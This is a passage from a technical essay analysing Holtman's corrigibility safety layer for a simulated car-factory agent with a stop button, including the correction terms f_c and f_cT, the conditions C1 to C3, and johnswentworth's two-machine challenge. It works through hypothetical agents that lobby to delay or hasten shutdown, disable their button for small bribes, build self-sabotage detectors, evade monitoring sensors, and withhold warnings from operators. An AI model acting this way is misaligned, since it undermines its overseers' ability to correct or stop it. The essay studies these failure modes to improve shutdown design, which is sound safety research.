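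A large penalty also makes extortion easier. Suppose an attacker threatens to remove f_c unless the agent hands over 2 cars, which are worth 4. Without the penalty, losing f_c would lower the agent's utility by about 9.4, so the agent should hand over the cars only if it thinks the attacker is at least 43% likely to follow through. With the penalty, a 0.04% chance, or 1 in 2,500, is enough. Holtman notes that such an attacker gets the cars "even if the threat is not very credible". If the attacker repeated the threat in the next step, the agent would have the same reason to comply.

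The agent may also put far too much effort into protection. Stopping production for one step loses 20, so a penalty of 10,000 makes this worthwhile to remove a hazard with about a 0.2% chance of altering the function. Holtman's example is an agent that builds elaborate defences against giant meteorites. In the follow-up paper, he adds that such measures might endanger people who never meant to attack the agent.

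That paper suggests a way to choose a more moderate number. Its design penalises intrusions into the space around the agent's computer. Holtman first caps the reward for cars at about twice the expected production rate, then sets the penalty just high enough to outweigh everything the agent could earn under the cap. In a factory that builds 10 petrol cars per step, the cap would be 20 cars, worth 40 per step or 40 / (1 − 0.9) = 400 over an endless future, so a penalty slightly above 400 would be enough.

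Capping the reward for cars would do more in the Cat's case than the penalty of 10,000, because the agent would get no reward for cars beyond the cap and no number of them could make the change worthwhile. The threshold for extortion would also rise, from 0.04% to about 1%. But the designer also has to cap every other source of reward and predict production well enough that the cap doesn't discourage honest improvements. Holtman calls this a balancing act and expects people to monitor the effects and adjust the numbers through the input terminal.

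### Testing C1 on a physical machine

A computer's memory can change without anyone interfering with it. Suppose every action carries a one-in-a-billion chance of a hardware fault that corrupts the reward function. Then the set dntu(x) is empty in every world state, so C1 is false everywhere and the theorem does not apply to this machine.

Better hardware would make the fault rarer but not impossible, and the definition of dntu(x) requires a probability of exactly zero. If the probability were one in a billion per action, an agent that acted once a second would have about a 3% chance of losing its utility function within a year.

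C1 must also hold in every world state, including states the agent would never reach. In one possible state, a meteorite is about to hit the computer, and C1 is false if the agent can't save its utility function there. Theorem 16 in the paper by Everitt and colleagues covers only histories that the agent's own actions produce.

Dropping the irrelevant states would help, but some strange ones have to stay. To calculate f_c, the agent works out the reward an R'_N agent would receive after people press the button, so C1 has to hold in that imagined future too. An R'_N agent ignores the button, so people who saw the factory still building petrol cars after a press might open the machine and rewrite its goals by hand. If they had any chance of succeeding, C1 would be false. An environment is therefore non-hostile in Holtman's sense only if people could not repair a disobedient version of the agent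 by overwriting its reward function.

### Why a small fault can change the best action

In the endless factory, a one-in-a-billion fault that stopped all production would lose at most 200, so it lowers the expected value of an action by less than 0.0000002. Lobbying means giving up a petrol car worth 2, ten million times as much, so the fault won't make lobbying worthwhile.

But the theorem states that two agents choose *exactly* the same action, and a tiny difference can reverse the order of two actions that are almost equally good. Suppose the button press is due at the end of the current step, and a faulty agent builds nothing. A fault then destroys 200 of future value for the R'_N agent but only 100 for the R agent, because the correction still adds 100 when people press the button.

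Suppose both agents can run an extra memory check that lowers the chance of a fault in this step from two in a billion to one in a billion, and the check uses resources worth 0.00000013. The check is worth 0.9 × 200 / 1,000,000,000 = 0.00000018 to the R'_N agent, so it runs the check, but only half as much, 0.00000009, to the R agent, so it doesn't. The two agents act differently, so the equation in the theorem is false.

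This difference is harmless. Exact ties are more worrying, because even a tiny fault probability can break them, and Holtman's layer works by creating ties. In the simulation where pressing or disabling the button left car production unchanged, the agent had no preference between interfering and leaving the button alone. On a real machine, a slight difference in the risk of a fault could create one. Making interference use up substantial resources, as Holtman advises, therefore also protects against small errors, because it replaces the tie with a preference too large for them to reverse.

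A designer would want a theorem with a weaker conclusion that still holds when C1 fails in small ways. Holtman suggested that such a theorem could show that the complete formulas by which the two agents choose their actions are identical up to the points where one agent fails to protect its reward function. He did not develop the idea and listed the question as open. A brief literature search found no established way to reason about such weak equivalence.

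The Cat shows that the two agents can act differently even before one of them loses its function, which makes the problem difficult. At a lobbying power of 1.5, the R agent starts lobbying two steps before it changes its function, because what would happen after the change affects its earlier choices. A useful theorem would have to bound how much a possible future loss can influence present actions, perhaps by the probability of the loss times the largest difference it could make. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (Nayebi, 2025) takes a different approach to guarantees over many steps, with a different kind of agent.

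### Failing gracefully

If C1 can't hold perfectly, it matters what happens when it fails. A system *degrades gracefully* if it keeps some of its safety properties when part of it breaks. Holtman considers two ways to achieve this.

The first is an alarm. A designer could add a term to the reward function that makes the agent warn people when it calculates a high probability that its successor will lose the function. Holtman expects this to be straightforward to build. He also expects agents to call for help even without this term, if help would make the attack less likely to succeed.

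That second expectation is reasonable for stoppable variants of the Weasel, but not for the Cat. An agent about to accept 6 cars gains from the change and has no reason to ask anyone to prevent it. A built-in alarm term could still work, provided it outweighs the bribe the agent would lose if people intervened. The term would have to penalize silence rather than reward sounding the alarm, since a generous reward might lead the agent to seek out threats to report.

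In the follow-up paper, Holtman places the computer in its own building, with about 5 metres of mostly empty space around it. Sensors on the computer monitor this zone and alert human responders when something enters, so the alarm doesn't depend on the agent's willingness to call them. The sensors guard against both outsiders and the agent itself, which might send one of its robots to tamper with the computer.

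A clever agent might find a way past the sensors, so Holtman proposes a decoy. Designers would build a second zone in the factory, with the same sensors around a simple button that safely shuts the agent down, and give the agent a high reward for pressing the button undetected. An agent that learned to defeat the sensors would then do better to use the trick on the decoy first. Holtman accepts that no arrangement can make the computer completely secure against the most motivated attackers.

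The other approach is to limit what the agent does after an attack succeeds. Holtman finds the runs with the Cat "very encouraging" for this approach, because an agent that expects to lose its utility function has an incentive to arrange things so that its successor still serves the original function as well as possible. At a power of 1.5, for example, the successor never gets to lobby.

In the same runs, however, the agent restrains its successor by getting people to press the button early, which itself violates the third requirement. It does this only when it loses fewer cars that way than by letting the successor lobby. At powers of 0.6, 1, 2.5 and 8 it takes no precautions, and the successor delays or prevents the press. The damage is limited as measured by R, but R does not depend on when people press the button, so this limit does little to protect their control over the agent.

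Holtman leaves open whether explicit penalty terms would make the agent fail more safely. He takes the simplicity of the 10,000 penalty as a sign that general designs may exist. He also asks whether a smart attacker could turn the agent's own preparations against people. In the runs at powers of 2 and 4, the Cat's offer makes the agent lobby, and the Cat never has to hand over a car.

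## How dropping one condition exposed a flaw in the design

Holtman could not find a way to complete his proof without a condition like C3, which requires the rest of the world to behave the same whether the agent's memory holds R, R'_N or R_S. Either the agent's safety depended on this condition, or he had missed a better argument. To find out, he asked whether an agent could make C3 false by its own actions, and whether it would gain by doing so.

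The agent can build a device that detects which reward function the agent's computer holds and acts on the result. The harmful version slows or stops the production of electric cars when it detects R_S. Holtman calls this *virtual self-sabotage*, and in a world without C3, the agent with the correction term f_c has an incentive to do it.

### A device that never fires

In the real factory, the device does nothing because it recognises only the pattern of R_S in the agent's memory. The agent acts on R_S after people press the stop button, but its memory holds R both before and after the press.

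But the device does affect the agent's calculations. When people press the button, f_c adds what the agent would have earned from petrol cars and subtracts what it is about to earn from electric ones. To calculate the second amount, the agent imagines the same world with R_S in its memory. If that world contains the device, the detector finds R_S and production drops. The agent then subtracts the earnings of a sabotaged factory, although the real factory runs normally.

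Suppose the factory never closes, the discount factor is 0.9, and the device cuts production from 10 electric cars per step to 1.

| Value at the moment of the press | Without the device | With the device |
|---|---|---|
| First term of f_c: petrol cars for ever | 200 | 200 |
| Subtracted term: electric cars with R_S in memory | 100 | 10 |
| Correction f_c | 100 | 190 |
| Real earnings from electric cars | 100 | 100 |
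| Total | 200 | 290 |

The press now brings a profit of 90, because the real earnings are 100 and the subtracted term is only 10. The original proof used C3 to set these two amounts equal in the step showing that the agent's future is worth the same with or without a press.

The protection term g_c limits the sabotage but doesn't prevent it. A device that stopped electric production completely would trigger the penalty of 10,000, but a device that allows one electric car per step avoids it, because the value under R_S stays at 10, above the threshold of 5.

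Suppose building the device takes all of step 3, which loses the agent 20. If people press the button after step 6, the profit of 90 is worth about 59 when discounted to step 3, so the agent gains about 39 overall. An agent with no influence over people would therefore still build the device. An agent that can lobby will also want people to press the button sooner. At a lobbying power of 0.6, lobbying in steps 4 and 5 makes them press it at the end of step 5. This raises the discounted profit by about 6.6, while the agent forgoes petrol cars worth about 3.4.

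The imagined R_S agent would want to dismantle the device, so the trick works best if dismantling is slow. If it took three steps with no production, the subtracted term would be 0.9³ × 100 = 72.9 and the profit would be about 27. Discounted to step 3, the profit is about 18, which no longer justifies giving up a whole step of production but would still justify giving up one or two cars.

Holtman added the device to his simulator as an action available in step 3. Without lobbying, people would press the button after step 6.

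| Lobbying power | Steps 1 and 2 | Step 3 | Afterwards | When people press the button |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | Builds petrol cars | Builds the device | Lobbies twice | After step 5 |
| 0.7 and 0.8 | Lobbies twice | Builds the device | Lobbies once | After step 4 |
| 1.0 | Builds petrol cars, then lobbies once | Builds the device | Lobbies once | After step 4 |
| 1.5 | Lobbies twice | Builds the device | Does not lobby | After step 3 |

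All of this lobbying is for an earlier press, which violates the third of the five requirements. In most runs, the lobbying starts before the device exists, because the agent already expects the profit.

### Shielding the computer

C3 is a condition on the physical world, so one remedy is to build hardware that satisfies it. Designers can shield the computer so that less information about its memory leaks out, and add noise so that a detector can't decode what still leaks.

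An imperfect shield might be enough. Suppose the device takes a single reading just after the press and then either cuts production for good or leaves it alone. Let q_S be the probability that it cuts production when the memory holds R_S, and q_R the probability that it does so by mistake when the memory holds R. False alarms reduce the real earnings, so the agent's profit from the press is

90 × (q_S − q_R)

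If the device takes a full step to build, as before, it is worth building only if the two probabilities differ by more than about 0.34. But if it takes only as many resources as one petrol car, a difference of about 0.03 is enough. A patient agent can also overcome noise by taking more readings. If a detector is right 55% of the time on a single reading, the majority of 1,000 independent readings is right about 99.9% of the time. Designers would have to hide the signal well enough that repeated readings don't reveal it, and also stop the agent from drilling through the shield.

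Even a perfect shield fails if the agent wrongly believes that a detector would work. The agent uses its own predictions to choose actions and compute f_c. If it predicts that the detector would detect R_S through the shield, it will use 10 in the subtracted term instead of the correct 100. It will then build the detector and lobby for an early press, just as it would if the detector worked.

The agent won't discover this mistake through ordinary experience. The computer never holds R_S alone, so the agent expects no signal from the detector, and a detector that doesn't work gives none. The agent would have to test the detector separately, for instance by loading R_S into a second computer.

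In his follow-up paper, Holtman applies the condition to the agent's model of the world instead of to the world itself. The agent uses one learned function to predict the state of the world outside its computer from its estimate of the current state and its next action. The reward function in the computer is not an input, so the agent can't predict that a detector would respond to the reward function, even if one would in reality. The agent's indifference to who controls future changes of goal therefore no longer depends on the physical world satisfying a condition like C3.

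The drawback is that if such a detector did exist, the agent's model could not represent it correctly. Holtman speculates that some learning systems might make more prediction errors in a world that breaks the condition, so physically satisfying the condition could still make the agent slightly safer.

### Keeping R in memory

Holtman's mathematical remedy is a new correction term, f_cT, which removes the difference that the detector tests for. Under f_c, the agent imagines two futures, and its memory holds a different function in each. Under f_cT, the memory holds R in both, but the imagined agent chooses its actions and scores the results as if it held R'_N or R_S.

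In a simpler notation than Holtman's, let W(s, Rx) be the value of a future that starts in the state Rx, where the memory holds R and the agent acts on s and scores by s. Then

f_cT(Rx) = W(R'_N, Rx) − W(R_S, Rx)

In the second future, the detector reads R and gives no signal, as in reality. The imagined agent builds 10 electric cars per step, the subtracted term is 100, and the agent gains nothing from the device.

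A detector that looks for R does no better. It would cut production in the real factory to 1 electric car per step, worth 10 in all, but it would do the same in the imagined future, so the total at the press would be 10 + 200 − 10 = 200. The next table compares the two corrections for several devices, each of which cuts electric production from 10 cars per step to 1 when triggered.

| Trigger | Total at the press with f_c | Total at the press with f_cT |
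|---|---|---|
| No device | 200 | 200 |
| The memory holds R_S | 290 | 200 |
| The memory holds R | 110 | 200 |
| Someone has pressed the button | 200 | 200 |

An enemy could exploit the third case against an agent with f_c by installing a detector for R. The press would then cause a loss of 90, so the agent would have a reason to delay it. With f_cT, neither the agent nor an outsider can create an incentive this way.

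The last case is harmless under both corrections. Whether someone has pressed the button is a fact about the world outside the reward function, and it is the same in the real and imagined futures. Holtman notes in the follow-up paper that, for the same reason, a sensor inside the input terminal doesn't threaten the agent's indifference, even if its readings perfectly match the signals in the computer. Only a sensor that reads the copy inside the computer would threaten it.

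### Why two of the three conditions drop out

The original proof needs C3 and C2 to replace R with R_S or R'_N in the probabilities and rewards. With f_cT, neither replacement is necessary, because on both sides every probability already has the form p(Rx, a, Ry) and every reward after the press has the form R_S(Rx, Ry).

Even a reward function that breaks C2 therefore does no harm under f_cT. Suppose R_S gave an extra reward of 1 for each step with R in memory. For a factory that never closes, this bonus is worth 1 / (1 − 0.9) = 10. Under f_c, the real agent would receive the bonus after the press but the imagined agent with R_S in memory would not, so the agent would gain 10 from the press. Under f_cT, both receive it and the two amounts cancel.

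The proof still has to remove the branches in which something changes the reward function. For this, Holtman needs CC1, a version of C1 that applies to the new comparison agents, which keep R in memory. The Unstoppable Weasel and the Bribal Cat are still a problem, since a weasel that chews the wiring destroys R whichever correction the agent uses.

The new theorem also means something slightly different. The old one compared the agent with separate machines that held R'_N or R_S. Without C3, that comparison doesn't always hold. For example, a world might give free petrol cars to any machine with R'_N in memory, which would change which actions are best for that machine. The new theorem compares the agent with one that also holds R but acts on R'_N before the press and on R_S after it. This change matters little to a designer, since the machine in the factory does hold R.

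The agent still bases its compensation on a future that won't happen, in which it ignores the press and keeps making petrol cars. Other indifference designs have had problems with such futures. *Two problems with causal counterfactual utility indifference*, a post on the Alignment Forum, examines an agent whose button has a hidden mechanism. The mechanism has a tiny chance of jamming the button and an equal chance of pressing it by itself. The agent's utility function counts only these two cases. Nobody's push makes a difference in either case, so the agent has no reason to push the button or guard it.

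But the agent also ignores nearly everything that is likely to happen. If the utility function gives the two cases equal weight, the agent will bet at slightly better than even odds that the button will stay up, even when it knows that someone is about to push it and that it will almost always lose. The agent also cares about what people would do if the button jammed. If they would then use bombs, it has a reason to prevent this, perhaps by manipulating them. The post attributes both faults to the agent's neglect of likely cases, and its author is unsure whether any indifference method avoids them.

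Holtman's first correction has a similar weakness, since the device's benefit comes only from a future that never happens. With f_cT, the imagined R_S agent has the same memory as the real agent and acts the same way after the press, so no device can treat the two differently. The imagined R'_N agent, however, openly keeps building petrol cars after the press, and people may react to that.

### When a proof's condition points to a flaw

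Holtman's earlier simulations couldn't have revealed the flaw. No action in the original car factory could make the world respond to the agent's memory, so C3 was true there by construction. He worked out which action to add from his difficulty with the proof. That difficulty only hinted that the theorem was false without C3, since a theorem can be true even when a proof is missing. The simulation with the device confirmed that it was false, because a single world in which the agent lobbies is a counterexample.

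Some conditions in a proof are only there for convenience. The agent's rule for breaking ties, for example, makes two formulas match exactly, and the agent gains nothing by getting around it. C3 was different because it described the world, which the agent can change. For each condition that describes the world, a designer can ask whether the agent could make it false and what it would gain by doing so.

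Holtman concludes that C2 and C3 come mostly from his model and notation and are not fundamental requirements for corrigibility. The success of f_cT supports this, but an agent built with f_c would still need hardware that satisfied C3, and would need to know that the hardware satisfied it. The agent can also make CC1 false, for instance by accepting the Cat's bribe, and Holtman writes that the behaviour of the agent with f_cT in such cases "is not well understood".

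## What an agent can do while meeting every requirement

The Weasel, the Cat and the self-sabotage device all do harm by making one of the proof's conditions false. An agent can also do things its operators would object to while C1, C2 and C3 all hold. Until people press the button, the theorem guarantees only that Holtman's agent acts exactly like an R'_N agent. In some situations an R'_N agent would waste resources, sell its stop button or lobby, and Holtman's agent would do the same.

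### Investing in a line it will never use

Holtman tested how the agent with the correction term f_c invests. In one set of runs, the agent can stop production for one step to raise its output of petrol cars from 10 per step to 20. The option is open in only one step of each run, and people press the button after step 6. The agent invests if the option comes in step 3, 4, 5 or 6, and declines only if it comes in step 7. When it invests in step 6, it gives up ten petrol cars for an improvement it never uses.

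In a factory that never closes, carrying on as before is worth 200 to the agent, while idling for one step and then building 20 petrol cars per step is worth 0.9 × 400 = 360. When people press the button, f_c credits the agent with the value of all the cars it would have built on the new line, so the investment is still worthwhile under the agent's utility function. By the same arithmetic, the agent would stop production for up to six steps to get such a line, even if people pressed the button as soon as the line was finished.

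The agent also passes up investments that people would want. In other runs, it can stop production in step 3 to improve the electric line. It declines an improvement to 20 electric cars per step, because 20 electric cars earn no more before the press than 10 petrol cars do. In a factory that runs forever, that improvement would lose 20 in step 3 and gain 10 per step from step 7 onwards, and those gains are worth about 66 when discounted to step 3. If the improvement allows 25 electric cars per step, the agent invests and starts building electric cars in step 4, before anyone has asked for them.

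In his follow-up paper, Holtman compares the agent with uncorrected agents. Here the improvement raises petrol production from 10 to 16 cars per step. An uncorrected agent with a lobbying power of 0.2 invests in steps 3 to 5 but not in step 6, when it is too late to recover the investment before the change. With a power of 0.5, it invests even in step 8, because its lobbying has postponed the change for long enough. The agent with the safety layer doesn't lobby but still invests in step 6.

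Holtman calls this "bureaucratic blindness" and thinks it can be useful. Civil servants go on granting solar subsidies under the current rules until the policy changes, even if they know the subsidies have failed. Large companies often let a project team leave cancellation off its list of risks. A team that plans this way doesn't lobby upper management to keep the project going, so management stays in control.

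The comparison works better for the lobbying than for the waste. Managers who intend to cancel a project can tell the team to stop buying equipment. The agent already knows when people will press the button, so telling it makes no difference, and they have to press sooner to prevent the waste. None of this breaks a requirement. The fifth requires the agent to pursue its normal goal, and it does so until someone presses the button.

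### No reason to speak up

When Soares and colleagues first described corrigibility informally, they hoped for an agent that helps its programmers correct it. Indifference doesn't produce such an agent. Suppose the agent in the endless factory works out what is wrong with petrol cars before people do, and could warn them by giving up one car. In Holtman's list of actions, this warning is the same as lobbying for an earlier press. The agent values warning people at 198 and staying silent at 200, so it stays silent. The correction removes the agent's incentive to change the timing of the press by any means, so it suppresses honest advice along with manipulation.

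Holtman rightly presents the indifference as an advantage, since the agent won't try to slow people down while they discover a problem, discuss it and decide what to do. But people must find the problem without the agent's help, and he expects this to take longer with advanced agents, whose misbehaviour may look unlike anything that people or companies do. He also points out that exploiting a loophole may be very profitable for the agent's owners. If only the owners may press the button, a perfectly corrigible agent could keep doing this for a long time.

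The agent will also accept a bad correction. In one variation on the factory example, people go back to preferring petrol cars after the change and restore the old reward function. The agent goes along with this, although it raises the risk of runaway global warming. Holtman argues that the safety layer makes the agent safer, but makes the world safer only to the extent that people use their control well.

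### What it takes to buy the button

In the runs where the agent could press or disable its button in step 3, a 1% rise in that step's production was enough to make it do one or the other. For ten petrol cars, that rise is a tenth of a car, worth 0.2. If the agent disables the button, it builds petrol cars for the rest of the run.

The Bribal Cat had to offer more than four cars for the correction term, because a successor without f_c would waste cars on lobbying. Disabling the button has no such drawback, so if it also takes no resources, an outsider could get the agent to do it for any fraction of a car. The deal would leave the reward function unchanged, so C1 would hold throughout. The theorem would still apply, since an R'_N agent would make the same deal.

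Holtman assumes that R_N contains no incentive of this kind. He accepts that a clever attacker might create one, and leaves such attacks for others to study. He proposes making interference require more resources. One example is a button that people press by telling the control centre to stop sending signed messages.

The process that checks for these messages runs inside the agent's computer, and the agent has a reason to leave it alone because the agent protects that process along with its reward function. Suppose that stealing the key needed to fake the messages would take the factory's whole production for ten steps. The agent would lose about 130 in reward, so an attacker would have to offer about 65 petrol cars, delivered at the start, instead of a fraction of one.

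The design does less to stop the agent from pressing its own button than from disabling it, because Holtman considers an agent that silently disables its button the greater danger. Anything that interrupts the messages counts as a press, and cutting a cable or jamming a receiver may take very little effort. A penalty for intrusions into a zone around the computer could cover the receiver too, though the agent might find loopholes in the definition of the zone.

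### Engines and hobby clubs

With the protection term g_c, the agent builds a second petrol line only if the line has a stop function. With f_c alone, it is indifferent to whether the line has one, because the simulated line stops only if the main agent sends it a signal, and an agent acting on R'_N would never send one. In the future that determines the compensation, lines with and without a stop function therefore run forever and are worth the same.

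The agents also differ in when they send the signal. The agent without a correction sends it one step before people press the button, so that the second line stops on time. The agents with f_c wait until people have pressed the button. Because the signal takes a step to arrive, the second line builds another ten petrol cars, worth −20 under R_S.

No threshold or penalty in g_c would help with a line that builds only petrol engines, because R_S counts only finished cars. If a stop function took as many resources as one car, the agent would leave it out unless it expected to need it for its own work. After the button press, the line could keep using steel and floor space while the main agent collected its full reward for electric cars.

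Holtman considers penalising the agent for any sub-agent it created that nobody can stop. A designer would then have to define both "created by the agent" and "stopped" with as few loopholes as possible. His example is a hobby club that the agent founds and subsidises, where people meet to have fun and build engines for the agent's petrol cars. After the stop button is pressed, the agent would probably end the subsidy. It is less clear whether the agent may disband the club, or whether it must stop the members from starting another with their own money.

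He suggests property rights as a starting point. "Stopping" could mean minimizing motion and energy use in the parts of the world that the agent owns. But this leaves out any machine the agent has sold or given away. An agent with f_c would have no reason to avoid such transfers, and might prefer them if the new owner kept producing engines.

In the paper's conclusion, he proposes a different use for R_S. R_S would make the agent quickly accept an authorised update to R_N, and people would write the stopping instructions into that update. They could then refer directly to the engine line causing trouble, instead of foreseeing it before starting the agent. The instructions would be easier to write, but a line built without a stop function would still lack one when the update arrived.

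### The two-machine challenge

In these examples, the agent is at worst indifferent to building something unstoppable. A dispute on the Alignment Forum produced a case in which it has a preference. *A Shutdown Problem Proposal* (johnswentworth, 2024) described a different approach to the shutdown problem, and a commenter asked whether johnswentworth knew that Holtman had solved the problem in 2019. After about an hour with Holtman's paper, johnswentworth replied that "it basically doesn't work".

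johnswentworth mainly objected that, before people press the button, the agent acts as if it will maximise R'_N for ever, so it has no reason to build machines that shut down. He also disliked the model's assumption that the agent can observe everything. A defender of the paper pointed to the simulation with the second petrol line and offered to program any example that johnswentworth thought would break the design. johnswentworth proposed one in which the agent's only choice is which of two machines to create at the start. The first makes one petrol car per step for ever. The second makes one petrol car per step until people press the button, then one electric car per step. He claimed that an agent with f_c alone would prefer the first machine, which ignores the button. He expected the same of an agent with g_c, but with less confidence.

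The exchange ends there. As of July 2026, *A Shutdown Problem Proposal* showed no reply to the challenge.

The example is small enough to work out by hand. The figures below are new calculations from Holtman's definitions, not taken from his simulator or the discussion. They assume a discount factor of 0.9, an infinite time horizon and a press after six steps. All values in the table are discounted to the first step, except those in the two rows on the press.

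| | Machine that ignores the button | Machine that switches |
|---|---|---|
| Petrol cars built before the press | 9.4 | 9.4 |
| Future at the press, scored by R_S | −20 | 10 |
| Correction f_c at the press | 40 | 0 |
| Whole future with f_c alone | 20 | 14.7 |
| Whole future with f_c and g_c | −99,980 | −40,936 |

With f_c alone, johnswentworth is right. The machine that ignores the button keeps making petrol cars, which are worth −2 each under R_S, but the correction f_c adds 40. From the press onwards, the agent gets −20 + 40 = 20, as if petrol cars were still worth 2 each. The other machine switches to electric cars, which are worth 1 each under both reward functions, so both terms of f_c are 10 and cancel, and the agent gets only 10.

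The theorem predicts this behaviour. Before the press, the agent has to choose as an R'_N agent would, which without g_c means scoring cars by R_N. It therefore prefers a petrol car worth 2 to an electric car worth 1 in every step after the sixth. The example is consistent with the proof, but the proved behaviour is wrong in this case.

The protection term reverses the choice. It subtracts 10,000 in any step that starts with the future worth less than 5 under R_S. With the machine that ignores the button, the future is always worth −20, so the penalty applies in every step and adds up to 100,000. With the switching machine, the future is worth −2 − 0.9 × 2 + 0.81 × 10 = 4.3 two steps before the press, which is still below 5. One step before the press, it is worth −2 + 0.9 × 10 = 7, so the penalty applies only in the first five steps and adds up to 40,951. If the press came later, the penalty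 would apply in more steps, but the switching machine would still be the better choice because its penalties end.

So johnswentworth's second guess is wrong for his own example, but a small change to the example makes it right. Suppose the agent also has the usual factory, with a working electric line. An R_S agent could then earn 100 from the factory and lose at most 20 through the machine, so the future under R_S would never fall below 5 and g_c would never apply. The agent would again prefer the machine that ignores the button, by about 5.3.

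He also suspected a mistake in Holtman's proof that the agent protects R_S. The example doesn't show one, because that proof concerns the reward function in the agent's own computer. A machine is part of the rest of the world, so it changes the real earnings and the subtracted amount equally, as the broken electric line does.

### When other machines listen to the button

The defender's simulation and the challenge produce different results because the machines receive the order to stop differently. The second petrol line waits for a signal from the main agent, while the switching machine reads the button directly and so switches even in the imagined future where the agent ignores the press. The correction then compensates the agent for its own change of goals but not for what the machine does.

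This also gives the agent a reason to care whether people press the button. Suppose the switching machine is already running beside the usual factory, so that g_c doesn't apply. The machine's output is worth 14.7 if people press the button after step 6 and 20 if they never do. The agent would give up two petrol cars, worth 4 in total, to disable the button. With ten such machines, it would give up 26 cars.

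If the machine is all the agent has, g_c instead gives it an incentive to get the button pressed. Suppose the agent gets one chance, in the first step, to persuade people to press the button at the end of that step. It will do so, because its future is then worth 2 + 0.9 × 10 = 11, compared with about −30,936 if it doesn't and the penalty applies in steps 2 to 5. (There is no penalty in step 1, because an R_S agent could still use the chance and earn 7.) Holtman's statement that g_c creates no incentive to press the button holds when only the agent's reward function responds to the press. If other equipment responds too, the R'_N agent may gain from a press, and the real agent acts the same way.

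Engineers normally want dangerous machines to have their own connection to the emergency stop, so that they stop even if the main controller fails. With this safety layer, such connections can bring back the incentive to interfere. Routing every stop signal through the main agent removes this incentive, but then all the machines depend on that agent to obey.

The design in *A Shutdown Problem Proposal* handles the two machines better. It has two decision-makers, each able to veto an action in favour of some default. The first pursues the normal goal and plans as if nobody will press the button, whatever happens. The second pursues the shutdown goal and plans as if someone certainly will. By the same arithmetic, the first values both machines at 20. Assuming a press right after the choice, the second values the machine that ignores the button at −20 and the other at 10. If the default is to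 do nothing, the second therefore vetoes the machine that ignores the button.

One commenter worried that the second decision-maker in that design would veto any investment that pays off only after the expected shutdown, roughly the opposite of Holtman's agent and its unused petrol line. johnswentworth replied that this depends on how designers write the shutdown goal. He also acknowledged that nothing in the design makes the agent keep the button working or keep its human operators alive.

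### Lobbying for other reasons

When Holtman revised *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation* in 2020, he added a warning that an agent can provably satisfy all six requirements and still do some "lobbying for other reasons". His follow-up paper gives an example, using a setup where people change the agent's reward function at an input terminal instead of pressing a button.

Holtman extended the car factory example by giving the people a second decision, which is whether to attack the factory. If they change the reward function and the agent keeps building petrol cars, they try the terminal again, without effect, and conclude that something has broken. After three steps of unwanted petrol cars, they attack the factory and permanently disable the equipment that only petrol cars need. The agent can lobby to delay this attack, just as it can lobby to delay the change to the reward function.

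The real agent switches to electric cars as soon as people make the change, so they never attack. But its compensation is the value of a future in which it ignores the change, and in that future they do. The agent's behaviour in the simulation depends on its lobbying power:

| Lobbying power | Lobbies before the change? |
|---|---|
| 0, 0.2 and 0.3 | No |
| 0.4, 0.5, 0.6, 0.7 and 0.8 | Yes, for a later change |
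| 1, 2 and 5 | No |

At a power of 0.4, the agent builds petrol cars for four steps and then lobbies for four, and people make the change after step 8 instead of step 6. In the imagined future, it lobbies four more times and delays the attack until the end of step 13. Without any lobbying, the attack would have come after step 9.

An agent that ignores the change loses only from the attack that follows it, which would cut its reward from 20 per step to 10. Delaying the change also delays the attack. Because of discounting, the agent does best to lobby as late as possible. At a power of 0.3, only four acts of lobbying are worthwhile, and all of them fit between the change and the attack, so they happen only in the imagined future. At 0.4, eight acts are worthwhile. They don't all fit after the change, so the agent starts in step 5, in the real factory. At a power of 1 or more, a single act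 holds off the attack for at least a whole step, and the agent can again wait until after the change.

Holtman finds it encouraging that the incentive disappears in the more powerful agents. This is only slightly reassuring, because those agents also plan to lobby, and only the timing stops them from carrying out their plans. If people had to pass a law in advance to allow an attack on a disobedient factory, even a very powerful agent could have a reason to lobby against the law before the change, although the agent would never give anyone cause to use it.

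In the same paper, Holtman proves, under a condition like C3, that the agent is indifferent to who or what controls the future signals from the input terminal. Lobbying to avoid an attack is consistent with that indifference because an attack by people on the factory is not one of those signals, but this distinction makes no difference to the people waiting for petrol production to stop.

Holtman accepts the limitation mainly because he sees no way to measure manipulation directly. Designers could use cameras to detect when one of the agent's robots restrains a person walking towards the terminal, and penalise the agent for it, but they can't build a sensor that gives a clear signal whenever the agent manipulates someone. The safety layer, by contrast, needs only signals that are easy to produce. Holtman was looking for ways to reduce the remaining incentive, but thought it unclear whether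 any design could remove it in every real case.

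## What the proof assumes about the agent's knowledge, and the dispute over the word "proven"

C1, C2 and C3 concern what happens to the reward function and how the world responds to it. Holtman's proof also depends on assumptions about what the agent knows. He builds these into the definitions of his model instead of listing them as conditions, so a designer who checks only C1 to C3 can miss them.

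The proof's largest assumption is that the agent has a perfect model of its world. The same function, p, defines both the physics of that world and the agent's predictions about it, so the agent is never wrong about the odds of anything. Holtman calls this agent "superintelligent", meaning as good as possible at maximising utility in its own universe. In a toy world of cars and lobbying, a short program can be that good, and all the simulations in his paper together take less than two seconds on one processor core.

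The agent also sees the complete world state. A real agent sees only part of it, through imperfect instruments, and has to treat any two states that look the same to it in the same way. This makes C1 harder to meet, because an agent that can't tell whether a weasel is under the floor must either guard its wiring all the time or sometimes lose its reward function. (Some later proofs cover agents with a partial view.)

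The proof assumes that the sensors report correctly on the button as well as the cars. R depends on what the button sensor reports, so the theorem is about that report rather than whether someone pressed the button. If a wire breaks and the sensor misses a press, the agent keeps building petrol cars, as the theorem predicts it would if nobody had pressed the button.

Because the agent's reasoning takes place outside the world, it is exact and uses no time or energy. This matters most for f_c, which requires values for two entire futures. A real machine could only approximate those values.

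### Agents that learn

Holtman extends the model to a learning agent by replacing p with p_L, which estimates the probabilities from the agent's experience so far. He writes that the proofs remain valid as long as p_L is, at every moment, consistent enough to satisfy C2, the condition that the score for a step doesn't depend on which of the three reward functions the agent has. p_L affects C2 because R contains f_c, which a learning agent computes from p_L.

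C2 alone is not enough. In the proof, Holtman also swaps one reward function for another inside every probability, which C3 permits. Those probabilities now come from p_L, so C3 has to hold in the agent's forecasts. C1 has to hold there too, which is awkward because a careful learner hardly ever gives anything a probability of exactly zero.

The agent also has to use the same forecasts for its plans and for the correction. Suppose it plans with a model in which building petrol cars forever is worth 200, while the separate, faster routine that calculates f_c values it at 204. A press then seems to add 4. If the agent could cause an unplanned press at the end of the current step, it would give up a petrol car worth 2 to gain 0.9 × 4 = 3.6. If both calculations used 204, the agent would be wrong about the future but would gain nothing from the press.

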